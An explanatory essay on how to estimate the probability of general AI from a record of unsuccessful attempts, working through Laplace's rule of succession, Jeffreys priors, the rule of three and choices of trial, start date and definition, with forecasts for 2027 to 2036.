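# How to forecast general AI from a record in which every attempt has failed

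## The problem and the record of attempts at general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition follows *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. People have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field of research. Nobody has yet succeeded by this definition, though looser definitions would give a different record.

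The simplest way to estimate how often something works is to divide successes by attempts. For n failed attempts at AGI, this gives 0/n, which is zero whether n is 1 or 1,000. Used as a forecast, it gives every future attempt a zero chance of success.

Using the past success rate as the probability of future success fails badly as a general rule. On the morning of 17 December 1903, the record of controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane stood at 0 out of n, and the Wright brothers flew that day. Everything that took people more than one try to achieve had such a record just before the first success. Alchemists, who spent centuries trying to make gold in a furnace and never did, also had a record of 0 out of n, so the fraction doesn't help distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one. The rule has the same trouble with runs of success. Davidson points out that it would make someone who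 had watched the sun rise three times certain of a fourth sunrise.

Ignoring the failures would be just as wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. (An article from the University of Sydney (2024) quotes both.) Anyone who shared Simon's confidence in 1965 should have been less confident by 1985. How much less is hard to determine, and depends partly on what kind of failures they were.

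### The attempts since 1956

An attempt here means a real project or programme that aims at AGI. People abandon some attempts outright and redirect others, keeping the broad aim but changing the design or settling for a nearer goal. Many attempts are still under way, so they have not failed. Statisticians call these cases censored because the data end before their outcomes are known.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study of artificial intelligence by ten people. They started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle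 was a lack of good programs, more than a lack of computing power. They promised "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems that summer. The University of Sydney article says they were convinced they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer. That overstates the proposal, though McCarthy privately hoped for more than it promised. Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, quotes him as hoping to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956.

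The foundation gave the Dartmouth workshop half of what its organisers had asked for, and the participants came at different times and kept to their own research, as McCarthy recalled half a century later in *The Dartmouth Workshop*. The breakthrough towards human-level AI that he had hoped for did not come that summer, and in 2006 he still saw no well accepted, plausible plan for reaching it. He thought the workshop's main product was the idea of AI as a branch of science, which many people then pursued in their own ways. Dartmouth was therefore a redirected attempt, if it was an attempt at AGI at all. Because people attended only part-time, it is better used as the date from which to start counting attempts than as the first failure.

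Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell were the stars of the workshop, though they stayed only a few days. Their next project, the General Problem Solver, had the most ambitious name in the record. Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) traces it to the summer of 1957, when the two studied a transcript of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems. They extracted from it a procedure called means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, recalls and applies an action that usually reduces differences of that kind, and repeats. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they turned this into a program that could solve problems in several fields if someone first described the field to it and listed the permitted moves.

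The General Problem Solver was general only within limits. It tended to keep pursuing subgoals of subgoals, with no way for its top level to regain control. Newell responded by moving to programs made of many separate condition-and-action rules and, in the last decade of his life, to Soar, a system meant to support a general theory of the mind. The General Problem Solver therefore counts as redirected, and work on its successor continued after Newell's death. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) still listed Soar as an active AGI project, under John Laird at the University of Michigan. This line of work, which began in 1957, could therefore be counted as one failure, as several, or as none so far.

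Japan's Fifth Generation project is the clearest example of an attempt that ended. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran it from 1982 to 1992 with ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). The engineers built computers that ran many operations in parallel and drew conclusions by formal logic. The planners' stated goal was hardware and software for "Knowledge Information Processing", a phrase Shapiro (1992) recalled in his evaluation of the project. That goal is well short of AGI, so a strict forecaster could leave the project out of the record.

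Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, conceded to the *New York Times* in June 1992 that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals" (a page at San José State University reproduces the story). Measured against those goals, the project was an abandoned attempt. Outside evaluators were more positive about the engineering. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credited the team with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software together, and with large gains from parallel computing.

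Cyc has gone on much longer. Doug Lenat started it in 1984, and his company, Cycorp of Austin, Texas, has tried to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, mostly by having staff write it down as logical statements. Fitzgerald and colleagues found it still active in 2020. Strictly, the project is unfinished, so a forecaster can count it as a failure only by setting a deadline, though most people would call thirty-six years without AGI a failure.

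All of these projects are famous, which makes them a poor sample. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active general AI project, and it found 45. In 2020, Baum and two colleagues searched again, adding a company database and a code repository, and found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017, raising that year's total to 70. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had lapsed. Fifteen new projects brought the 2020 total to 72, across 37 countries. The lists for the two years together contain 85 different projects.

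Fitzgerald and colleagues treat 72 as a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English. They defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, which is looser than Davidson's definition. They also counted a project as active if it had any visible update in the previous three years, even if it had since disbanded, so their number of lapsed projects is probably too low.

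The reasons projects lapsed are more informative than the number that did. The leaders of one project retired. Another, at Singapore's defence research agency, showed no visible activity after its leader left. Microsoft bought a third, the Montréal company Maluuba, and dissolved it. The head of a Swedish project moved to a different project on the same list. For most of the rest, the only information reported was that visible work had stopped. There is no report that anyone had shown any of the designs to be unworkable. A lapsed project is thus weaker evidence about the difficulty of AGI than the word "failure" suggests, since it may have run out of staff or money. It is still some evidence, because a team that was visibly close to success would have had less trouble keeping either.

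The 85 projects also did not have equal chances of success. The largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and many had five full-time people or fewer. The four largest in 2020 were two brain-simulation efforts based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London (which Google had bought in 2014) and OpenAI in San Francisco. Some projects overlapped. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, which used OpenCog's technology.

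Both laboratories are still at work in December 2026, so their attempts are unfinished. Most of the attempts that have already failed were made by small teams that drifted apart, while the attempts with the most people and money have no outcome yet. A forecaster who counted only completed attempts would be judging the largest projects by the record of much smaller ones. Counting the laboratories as failures would also be a mistake, because their outcome is not yet known.

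### Five ideas from probability

Turning such a record into a forecast takes a few concepts, all of which work outside AI.

A probability can be a degree of belief. If a friend tosses a coin and covers it, the result is already fixed, but someone who has not seen it can sensibly put heads at 50%. That number reflects what the person knows, and the friend, who peeked, may hold a different one. A probability of AGI by some date has to be a degree of belief too, because the coming decade will happen only once and has no frequency. Davidson presents his figures as reasonable degrees of belief, not as objective chances.

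A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Suppose a man has lost his keys and thinks they are probably in his coat. If he checks the pockets and finds nothing, he should become less confident that they are there. His confidence should fall much further if he turned out the lining than if he only patted the coat from outside. Seventy years without AGI are a similar unsuccessful search, and people disagree about both the prior and how thorough the search has been.

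Another model assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. A trial is whatever the model counts as one opportunity to succeed. For example, a drawing pin dropped on a table lands either point up or on its side. The chance of point up is the same on every drop, but nobody can work it out from the pin's shape. Each drop gives the observer a little more evidence about it. Applying this model to AGI means assuming that success is equally likely every year and that the failures so far are evidence of how likely it is. This is crude, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960.

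A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened so far. For a light bulb that has burned for two years, it is the chance of failure in the coming month. On the day of purchase, the chance that the bulb will fail in its twenty-fifth month is smaller, because it might fail before then. Hazards can rise with wear or fall once the weak bulbs have failed. A forecaster's estimate of a hazard can also fall while the hazard itself stays the same. If a drawing pin keeps landing on its side, its real chance of landing point up does not change, but the observer has growing reason to think that chance is small.

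A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to supply a base rate. For example, an insurer with a new 19-year-old customer who has no driving record looks at the claims of other 19-year-olds. It could equally look at owners of the same car or drivers in the same town, and each group would give a different premium. No rule settles which group is right. AGI also belongs to more than one reference class. It is among the ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build, and also among the rare inventions that transform work and society, and these two classes may give different base rates.

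### Seventy failed years, ten years ahead

One example can illustrate all the methods. The start date, from which failures count as evidence, is 1956, and each calendar year from 1957 to 2026 is one trial, which gives 70 trials and 70 failures. (Fitzgerald and colleagues also counted 70 projects for 2017, but this is a coincidence.) The methods are used to estimate the probability that somebody will build AGI by the end of 2036, ten years later.

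Counting years instead of projects avoids the problem of unfinished projects. OpenAI's attempt has no outcome yet, but we can already record that 2025 ended without AGI. But this method gives a year in which a few dozen people worked on AGI the same weight as a year in which many thousands did.

Davidson chose the same closing date in 2021, when sixteen years remained. His central estimate was about 8%, and other modelling choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. These figures are out of date because the record and the time left have both changed, but their spread shows how much the estimate depends on such choices.

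In a thought experiment, Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only one bulletin a year, reporting how many researchers and how much computing power had gone into AI and whether anybody had built AGI. This person would know nothing about what present AI systems can do, which is a severe restriction in 2026. Davidson meant the answer as a prior for people to revise with other evidence, not as a final forecast.

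A forecaster can use three families of methods. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and lowers the estimate of that chance after every failure. Reference-class methods base the starting probability on how often, or how quickly, comparable efforts succeeded in the past. Hazard-rate models let the chance of success rise or fall over time, for instance as researchers and computing power accumulate. Davidson combined these approaches by generalising Laplace's rule, using reference classes to inform the starting probability, and in some versions replacing calendar years with growth in research effort or computing power.

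## Deciding what counts as success, as a trial and as the start

The running example has 70 failures because it uses a strict definition of AGI, treats each calendar year as a trial and starts in 1956. With other defensible choices, the same history contains 13, 85 or about 7,000 failures, or already includes a success. A forecaster has to make these choices before calculating anything.

### Success

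Even the strict definition leaves much open. Davidson writes of "computer program(s)", so a collection of specialised programs would count as well as a single one. He also writes "as well as any human", which could mean as well as the best specialist in every field, a much higher bar than matching an ordinary worker. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that definitions like this leave at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

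Small differences in how a milestone is worded can change a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which sounds almost identical, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. These forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026, so the dates themselves are stale.

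Several people now say that AGI exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, make the most developed case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They look for strong performance (depth) across many domains (breadth), such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They argue that because no individual human is perfect or can do every cognitive task, it is unfair to demand either of a machine. They leave speed, efficiency and profitability out of the definition, treating them as possible results of general intelligence.

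According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in a text chat. Another team at San Diego found in March 2025 that people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged actual humans to be human. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and they consider that enough.

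Company leaders have made similar claims on weaker evidence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, and has noted that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has declared twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The second time was in September, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI trained that model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so Huang has a commercial interest in the claim.

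None of these grounds would satisfy the strict definition, even if we accepted them. Chen and colleagues deliberately drop the requirements of universality and cost. Amodei's comparison covers only one occupation. The popularity of agents shows that people find them useful, but not that they can do virtually everything.

Aguilera Briones tested a claim of this kind more systematically. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether it holds depends on what a definition measures:

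| What the definition measures | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of evidence about replacement |
| Levels of depth and breadth (Google DeepMind) | No: leading language models were at the first level, "Emerging AGI" |
| Range of mental abilities, compared with a well-educated adult (a group of 33 authors) | No: very uneven abilities, with a serious weakness in storing long-term memories |
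| Efficiency in learning new skills (the researcher François Chollet) | No: the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of puzzles that humans find easy |

A further position is that the term is too empty for a yes or no, so it gives no verdict. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone. The sources used were from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might change some of the negative verdicts, but the disagreement between definitions is more durable.

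Someone who accepts the definition used by Chen and colleagues has a record of 68 or 69 failed years followed by a success in 2025 or early 2026, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 100%. Someone who keeps the strict definition still has only failures. Either position can be consistent, but switching between them is a mistake. A forecaster who tightens the definition each time a system meets it will always have a record of pure failure, and that record will contain no information about how hard AGI is. Taking the failures from a hard milestone and the starting probability from an easier one is also a mistake, and it's harder to spot. Davidson concedes that his judgements about the starting probability might not respond to small changes in the definition.

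The last year of the record needs a rule too. According to *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, OpenAI expected in August 2026 that by the end of the year it might have an internal system that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would call AGI. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether an unreleased system counts and who judges it. The cost requirement may also delay the verdict, because someone has to compare what humans and machines cost across a wide range of tasks. The running example keeps the strict definition and assumes no success in the last few weeks of 2026.

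### Trial

Projects seem the natural thing to count, because they are what succeed or fail, but it is hard to know how to treat the censored ones, which are still under way. An hour into a marathon, the only runners with a result are those who have dropped out, so judging by results alone would suggest that every runner fails.

The surveys by Fitzgerald and colleagues give 85 failures if every project listed in 2017 or 2020 counts as one, but only 13 if we count just the projects that had lapsed by 2020. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still active three years later, a loss of about 6.6% a year. At that rate, half of the 70 would still be running in 2027, so waiting for the remaining projects to finish would take too long to be useful.

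Counting project-years deals with this better. A project-year is one project working for one year. The 57 projects that lasted from 2017 to 2020 contributed three years each, or 171. If the 13 that lapsed and the 15 that were new in 2020 were each active for half of that period on average, they add another 42, for a total of 213 project-years without AGI. An unfinished project counts for the time it has already run, so we don't have to guess its outcome.

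Those 213 project-years cover the same history as three calendar years, so the larger number is not stronger evidence. About 71 projects were active at a time, so the chance of success in one project-year should be roughly 1/71 of the chance in one calendar year. A forecaster who changes the trial without adjusting the starting probability to match will get a different forecast from the same facts.

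A chance per project also needs an estimate of how many projects there will be. Suppose that each project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing AGI by the end of 2036. (The figure is invented for illustration.) If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* projects succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^*m*

The survey found 15 new projects in three years, or five a year. Suppose the 2020 list of 72 still held at the end of 2026. Ten more years at that rate would add 50 projects, making 122, and the formula gives about 11%. If 20 projects started each year instead, the total would be 272 and the formula would give about 24%. Both figures assume the same chance of success for each project. That is too simple, because a project founded in 2035 would have little time to succeed and should get a smaller chance than one founded in 2027.

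The figure of five a year is doubtful. Fitzgerald and colleagues could look back and find projects that were already active in 2017 but not yet public. They could not do the same for 2020, so their count of new projects is probably too low. They also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless the project explicitly aimed at AGI. There were too many of these to survey one by one, and they would have dominated the results. Leaving them out was sensible, but the language models that some people now call AGI came out of deep learning. The survey also excluded many groups that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Including those groups would raise the number of failures without adding much evidence.

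More seriously, the formula assumes that the projects are independent, and they are not. Many of those active in 2020 shared staff or a parent organisation, or collaborated with each other, and about half published code that others could reuse. Suppose ten projects all rely on one idea, which has a 10% chance of being right, and all of them will succeed if it is right. The chance of at least one success is 10%. If the ten had separate ideas, each with a 10% chance, it would be about 65%. Failures are also weaker evidence when projects share an idea. Ten failures caused by the same bad idea are close to a single failure, and they are little evidence about an eleventh project that tries something else.

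Learning creates a different kind of dependence between attempts, whereas one drop of a drawing pin doesn't affect the next. A team that studies why an earlier design failed may have a better chance because of that failure, as Newell presumably hoped when he moved on from the General Problem Solver.

The calendar year is a better basic trial than the project. It doesn't require a list of past projects or a prediction of how many will start, and it gives a chance per year directly, which is what most people want to know. The trials are still not independent, since largely the same people work on AGI from one year to the next and build on their earlier work. The main weakness of using calendar years is that early and recent years count equally. Davidson's alternative trials address this by using growth in research effort or computing power instead.

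### Start date

Davidson chooses the start date so that failures before it provide very little evidence about the chance of success after it. Similarly, someone checking whether an oven works would ignore the hour before it was plugged in. He considers five dates, each with some argument for it. The count below treats the year after each date as the first trial, as in the running example.

| Start date | Reason for starting there | Failed years to the end of 2026 |
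|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable at about this time | 26 |
| 1956 | AI became a field of research | 70 |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols | 376 |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate parts of their work, and AGI would automate all of it | 7,025 |

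Starting the count in 1945 instead of 1956 hardly matters, because it adds only 11 failures to 70. The choice between 1956 and 2000 matters more and depends on why the early attempts failed. If they never had enough computing power to succeed, their failures are weak evidence about attempts that do. If the main obstacle was a lack of good ideas for programs, as the Dartmouth organisers believed, the failures before 2000 are real evidence. Davidson's central estimate puts 85% of the weight on 1956 and 15% on 2000. His high estimate puts 80% on 2000.

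With an ancient start date, one trial per year and the same chance of success in each, the model makes AGI as likely in any year of antiquity as it is today. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's method, describes the assumption of a constant chance as especially hard to accept in this case. Nearly 7,000 failures from before 1956 would also outweigh the 70 since, although nobody had a computer for almost all of that time.

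Davidson's fix is to count an early year as only a fraction of a trial. He picks a quantity that indicates how much technical progress a year might have brought, and divides each year's figure by the average for 1956 to 2020, so a typical modern year still counts as one trial. For example, if the quantity is population and the modern average is taken as a round 5 billion, a year with 50 million people alive counts as one hundredth of a trial.

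Davidson tries three quantities. World population gives 168 trials between 5000 BC and 1956. The percentage growth of the world economy in each year gives 220. The percentage growth of French income per person, which stands in for technical progress in the most advanced countries, gives 139. He considers each quantity more relevant than the one before but harder to measure, because there are no national accounts from ancient times.

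With the two growth measures, the number of trials depends on how many times the total doubled and hardly at all on how many years that took, because adding up many small percentage increases is almost the same as counting doublings. If the world economy grew by 4% a year after 1956 (again a round number), one doubling took about 18 years and so counts as about 18 trials. Davidson's 220 early trials then correspond to 12 or 13 doublings of the economy over seven millennia. If the estimate of the ancient economy's size were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by only about 18 trials, so the poor data affect the result less than one might expect.

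Adding one trial for each of the 70 years since 1956 gives a total of 209 to 290 failures instead of 7,025. That is still three or four times as many as in the running example, and it lowers the final forecast moderately.

Weighting corrects for slow progress, which makes an ancient start date usable but not a good choice, because early work such as building medieval watermills was not an attempt at AGI. The weighted count is best used to check how much disagreement about the start date could change the answer. For the main calculation, 1956 is the most natural start date, with 2000 as the alternative for anyone who thinks that computing power was the main obstacle.

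### What to write down before calculating

Settling these points in writing makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the answer. The running example's choices follow each one.

- The definition of success, including which tasks, which humans and what cost: Davidson's strict definition.
- Who decides whether a system qualifies, and whether an unreleased one counts: the forecaster, on public evidence.
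- The trial, and the treatment of unfinished projects: a calendar year, which makes the status of individual projects irrelevant.
- The start date, with the reason for ignoring earlier failures and any weights for early years: 1956, because AI was not a field of research before then, with no weights.
- The number of failures so far: 70, for 1957 to 2026.
- The number of trials still to come before the forecast date: 10, for 2027 to 2036.

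## A first estimate from the rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to get a probability from the 70 failed years counted so far. It gives about a 1.4% chance that somebody builds AGI in 2027, and about a 12% chance of it happening by the end of 2036. Forecasters often use the rule to set a base rate for events that have seldom or never happened. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety used it to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) mention in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*.

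### The sunrise problem

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), first published in French in 1814, he took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. The sun had risen on every one of them, so he put the odds that it would rise again the next day at 1,826,214 to 1.

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the sunrise example back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise only probable. Richard Price disagreed. He imagined a person newly arrived in the world who grows more confident each time the sun returns, but never becomes certain.

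Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day and that the observer, knowing nothing about that chance, considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). For AGI, *p* is the unknown chance of success in any one year, and each year of failure corresponds to a sunrise.

Each failure makes high values of *p* harder to believe. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 70 failures in a row is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If *p* is 5%, it is about 3%, and if *p* is 10%, it is less than 0.1%. In general, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Every value of *p* started with the same weight, so after *n* failures its weight is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of success in the next trial is the average of *p* with these weights:

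∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) and the second equals 1/(*n* + 1).

Eric Neyman found a proof that needs no integrals, which he published as *An elegant proof of Laplace’s rule of succession*. He places random points on a circle, but the idea also works on a line. Pick *p* at random between 0 and 1. For each year, pick another random number between 0 and 1, and call the year a success if that number is below *p*. A run of *n* failures then means that *p* is the smallest of *n* + 1 random numbers. Each of them is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1). For the failures to continue through *m* more years, *p* must be the smallest of *n* + *m* + 1 numbers, and the chance of that is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance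 that a run of *n* failures lasts for another *m* trials:

chance of no success in the next *m* trials = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

chance of at least one success = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* is 1, the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2), as before.

The rule gives the same answer as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and dividing successes by trials. A record of 0/*n* becomes 1/(*n* + 2), which is small when *n* is large but never zero.

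### The running example

After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12.3%. A forecaster can also calculate the ten-year figure year by year, lowering the estimate after each imagined failure. The chance that all ten years pass without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81 and leaves a 10/81 chance of AGI.

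The chance of success reaches 50% when *m* is *n* + 1. After 70 failed years, that means another 71 years, so the rule gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2097.

Davidson made the same calculation in 2021, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, and got 16/81, or about 20%. He presented it as a starting point with serious problems, and his central estimate was much lower. Most of the drop from 20% to 12% since then comes from the shorter time left. With 64 failures and ten years to go, the rule would have given 10/75, or 13.3%, so the six extra failures account for only about one percentage point. If 2027 also passes without AGI, the chance for the nine remaining years will be 9/81, or 11.1%.

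### The Jeffreys prior

A uniform prior is one way to express ignorance, but statisticians have others. If every value of *p* is equally likely, then the values of *p*² are not, so whether a prior looks neutral depends on how the unknown quantity is written. Harold Jeffreys proposed a formula for choosing priors that avoids this problem. For a chance of success, the formula gives a prior with extra weight near 0 and 1. Davidson says this reflects the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

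The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 0.5/(*n* + 1). For 2027 that gives 1/142, or 0.7%. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over ten years gives a 6.4% chance of success by the end of 2036. Both figures are about half of Laplace's.

The two priors start from the same 50% and use the same record, but their forecasts end up far apart because they put different amounts of weight near 0. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a run of failures removes the weight near 1, so the result depends on how much weight the prior put near 0. The Jeffreys prior put more there. If we shrink the imaginary success and failure further, from a half each towards zero, the forecast falls back towards 0/*n*.

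The priors disagree this much mainly because the record contains no successes. If 10 of the 70 years had been successes, Laplace's prior would give 15.3% for the next year and the Jeffreys prior 14.8%. With no successes, the only ones in the calculation are the imaginary ones that each prior adds. Winkler and colleagues conclude that when accepted ways of expressing ignorance disagree this much, nobody can call the result objective. A forecaster who reports 12% has chosen a prior, even if it is a conventional one.

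### The rule of three

Medical researchers often face the same kind of record. A surgeon who has done an operation 70 times without a death still shouldn't tell the next patient that the risk is zero. The usual advice is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After *n* trials without the event, the upper limit for its chance per trial is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, for records of more than 30 patients.

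The 3 comes from finding the largest *p* that would still give the record a 5% chance of happening. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. For AGI, with 70 straight failures, the largest such *p* is 3/70, or about 4.3% a year.

This is only an upper limit. It rules out a chance of 10% a year fairly convincingly, but it fits 1% a year just as well as 1 in a million. Laplace's method gives nearly the same limit. After 70 failures, it puts 95% of the weight on values of *p* below 4.1%, but most of that weight is on much smaller values, so the average is only 1.4%.

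Treating the limit as a forecast can be badly misleading. A chance of 4.3% a year adds up to about 35% over ten years, nearly three times Laplace's figure. Combining several limits is worse because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, the pessimism compounds. Suppose a forecaster distinguishes five approaches to AGI, all pursued since 1956, and gives each the limit of 4.3% a year. Combining these limits gives about a 20% chance each year that at least one approach succeeds. But none of the five has succeeded in 70 years, so the limit for all of them together is still 4.3%.

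Choosing a high estimate to be cautious can backfire, as Winkler and colleagues show with an example from one of their own families. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To estimate the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false-alarm rate, but there had been no false alarms so far. The rule of three would put the rate at 3/13,000 and her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, 1/14,000, her chance was 5.3%. The higher rate would have made a dangerous illness look about a third as likely as it was.

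Whether a forecast of AGI should err high or low also depends on what it is for. Someone preparing for the dangers of AGI may prefer to err on the high side, but someone borrowing money against its arrival should err on the low side. Winkler and colleagues advise forecasters to give their best estimate with its full range of uncertainty, and to leave any allowance for caution to the decision.

### Even odds in the first year

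With no failures yet, *n* is 0, so at the start of 1957 Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI by that December and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, by the end of 1966. Even Herbert Simon allowed 20 years in his 1965 prediction, and the rule would have given 95% for the first 20 years of work.

In 1956, the rule would also have made the actual record look very unlikely, giving 70 straight failures a chance of 1/71, or about 1.4%. A reader's comment on Neyman's proof shows that a uniform prior makes every possible number of successes equally likely in advance. Nobody at Dartmouth would have believed that 70 years with no success were exactly as likely as 70 years with 35 successes. The Jeffreys prior does somewhat better, giving the record a chance of about 1 in 15, but it also starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. A prior that started much lower would have made the same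 record unsurprising.

Zabell calls the assumption behind the 50% the rule's Achilles heel. Defenders have usually replied that the rule is only for events about which we know nothing, but anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. The economist John Maynard Keynes made this point by asking whether, for somebody who knows no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true. Anyone who understands the definition of AGI can tell that one year's work is unlikely to produce it. Davidson makes the same objection by pointing out that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

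Seventy failures reduce the effect of this optimism but do not remove it. Under Laplace's rule, the failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Someone who already had doubts in 1956 should, on the same record, put the chance of AGI in the next ten years below the rule's 12%.

The 50% start also makes the start date matter more than it should. If the count starts in 2000, there are only 26 failures, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises to 10/37, or 27%. (Davidson's 2021 figure for the same start date was 43%.) Part of that rise is reasonable, because ignoring 44 failures should make a forecaster more hopeful. But the rule also resets the chance to 50% for 2001, which ignores any reasons people had by then to think AGI was difficult. Davidson found that the start date matters much less once the chance for the first year is realistic.

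### Years, months or decades

The rule's estimate depends on what we count as one trial. Laplace could count days, because the sun rises once a day, but attempts to build AGI have no such natural unit.

Sevilla and Erdil show this with an imaginary region called Exampletopia, where a seismograph has recorded no earthquakes for ten years. The local architects want to know the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada, the chief seismologist, counts the decade as one trial. After one trial without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next trial is 1/3, so she puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Her assistant, Byron, counts years. After ten quiet years, his chance that the next ten will all be quiet is

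11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

or about 52%. Ada and Byron have the same data and the same rule. If they had split the decade into *N* equal parts, they would have got (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which moves closer to 1/2 as the parts get smaller.

Ada and Byron disagree because they started with different beliefs about how common earthquakes are. Ada treated the decade as a single trial, so before looking at any data she gave it an even chance of being quiet. Byron treated each year as a trial and initially gave each one an even chance. Under the rule, that made the chance of ten quiet years in a row only 1/11. They both introduced these beliefs unintentionally when they chose a unit of time.

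The same thing happens with AGI:

| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036, after 70 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |

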